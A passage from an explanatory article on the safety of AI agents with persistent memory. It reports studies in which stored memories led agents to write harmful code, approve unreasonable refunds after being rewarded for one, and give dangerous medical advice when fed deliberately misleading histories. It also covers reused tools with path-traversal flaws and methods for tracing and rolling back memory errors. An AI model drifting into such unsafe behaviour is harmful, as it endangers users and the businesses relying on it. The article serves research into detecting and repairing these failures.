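So the content of the memories made the agents less safe, and retrieving more of them made the agents less safe still. The researchers read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memory explained how to carry out steps such as opening a container and putting something in it, but gave no reason to hold back. In other cases, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could finish a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. These made up as much as 39% of cases for one model in the simulated home, so part of the increase in unsafe responses reflects greater competence rather than less caution.

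Adding records of refusals to the memory kept the rate of harmful actions down, but the agents also refused more harmless requests. A refund agent that stores only completed refunds would have the original problem, because its memory would hold hundreds of examples of approving refunds and none of denying them.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe almost exactly this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They simulated 100 rounds between customers and a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, and tested the agent with ten further requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, they found that the agent had shortly before granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with good ratings. This is one simulated history, but it shows how a single run can change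 an agent's behaviour abruptly, whereas the loop of copied errors changes it gradually.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a request for which the previously successful response would be wrong. In one, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the histories, but with them even GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary memories would have this effect.

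The study's coding agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising what had worked, so it had no such misleading history. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing it to treat memories as references and decide from the current situation raised refusals to 66.9% and reduced working harmful code to 13.1% of requests.

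Tools that agents make can carry a weakness from a safe task to a dangerous one. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could save a tool for doing so. The second archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the chosen folder, and unpacking it carelessly could overwrite a system file. A test on the first archive would pass whether or not the tool checked for such paths. Across eight models, agents handled the second task in each pair unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of those cases the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. The study doesn't report how often agents would have made the same mistakes with fresh code, so it doesn't show that reuse caused them.

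### Tracing and removing an error

To undo an error, the shop has to know what came from it. Provenance records can show this if they also link each run to the lessons the agent had read. Someone can then follow the links from the first Canadian refund to everything that depends on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces errors in this way. An item is suspect only if a recorded dependency connects it to the fault, so the records of later domestic refunds would stay in the agent's memory.

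Links also let the agent examine a lesson before following it, as in WikiTrace. This check matters most for lessons from failed runs, because the model that writes them has to guess what went wrong. When Lee and colleagues gave agents only such lessons, the agents failed 9.3% of the Minecraft crafting tasks that they normally solved. The rate fell to 7.1% when the agents could also open the original runs. On science tasks the improvement was smaller, from 9.4% to 8.9%. The agent still has to open the linked run and read it correctly.

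After tracing the error, the system has to remove everything derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes withdrawing all of these items at once, before repairing any. The system then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, checks each rebuilt item, and returns it to service only if everything it depends on has also passed. It rebuilds only the items whose value best justifies the effort. This achieved more than 90% of the repairs that rebuilding everything would have, with 57% to 76% of the effort.

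Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after a source had changed. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design, since it withdraws every item the links reach and the experiment assumed the links were complete. On a set of tasks with external tools, it restored 45.1% of the repairable items when the source was corrected, but only 22.4% when the source was deleted. On another benchmark, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. Many derived items can't be rebuilt without their source, so removing an error thoroughly can also remove a lot of useful material.

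*MemTX* (2026) extends the repair to actions. In its example, an agent wrongly believes that a customer is entitled to a refund. When someone revokes that belief, the system also withdraws the customer summary based on it. It then reverses any actions it can, and records a refund that has already gone out as an escaped effect. Each tool has a fixed label as reversible or not, so the system can't represent a refund that is reversible only until the bank settles it. Like the other two methods, it can't repair something if nobody recorded its source.

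A system can also remove bad items without tracing them, by deleting those that have led to poor results. In the experiments on medical records, driving and network attacks, Xiong and colleagues deleted a stored run once the agent had retrieved it about five times or more and the average result was poor.

| Check used for storing and deleting | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
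| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Model's verdict, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Model's verdict, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when it relied on the strict check, but hurt two of them when it relied on the model's verdict, because the model's unreliable judgment had already let in bad runs and now also removed good ones.

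This kind of deletion would not remove the lesson about import duty, because every refund that follows it counts as a success. Nothing in the agent's memory can reveal the mistake, so the shop needs a check on outcomes that doesn't depend on the agent or the payment service, such as comparing each month's refunds with the duty passed on to customs. If the shop makes 50 refunds a day and 5% of them include duty, the first comparison would find about 75 wrong refunds. If they averaged $12 too much, the shop would have overpaid $900.

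Good links would then let it withdraw the lesson and the 75 runs together. Few systems seem ready for this. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving material than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability. Rollback would also restore only the agent's memory, so the shop would still have to ask 75 customers to return the money.
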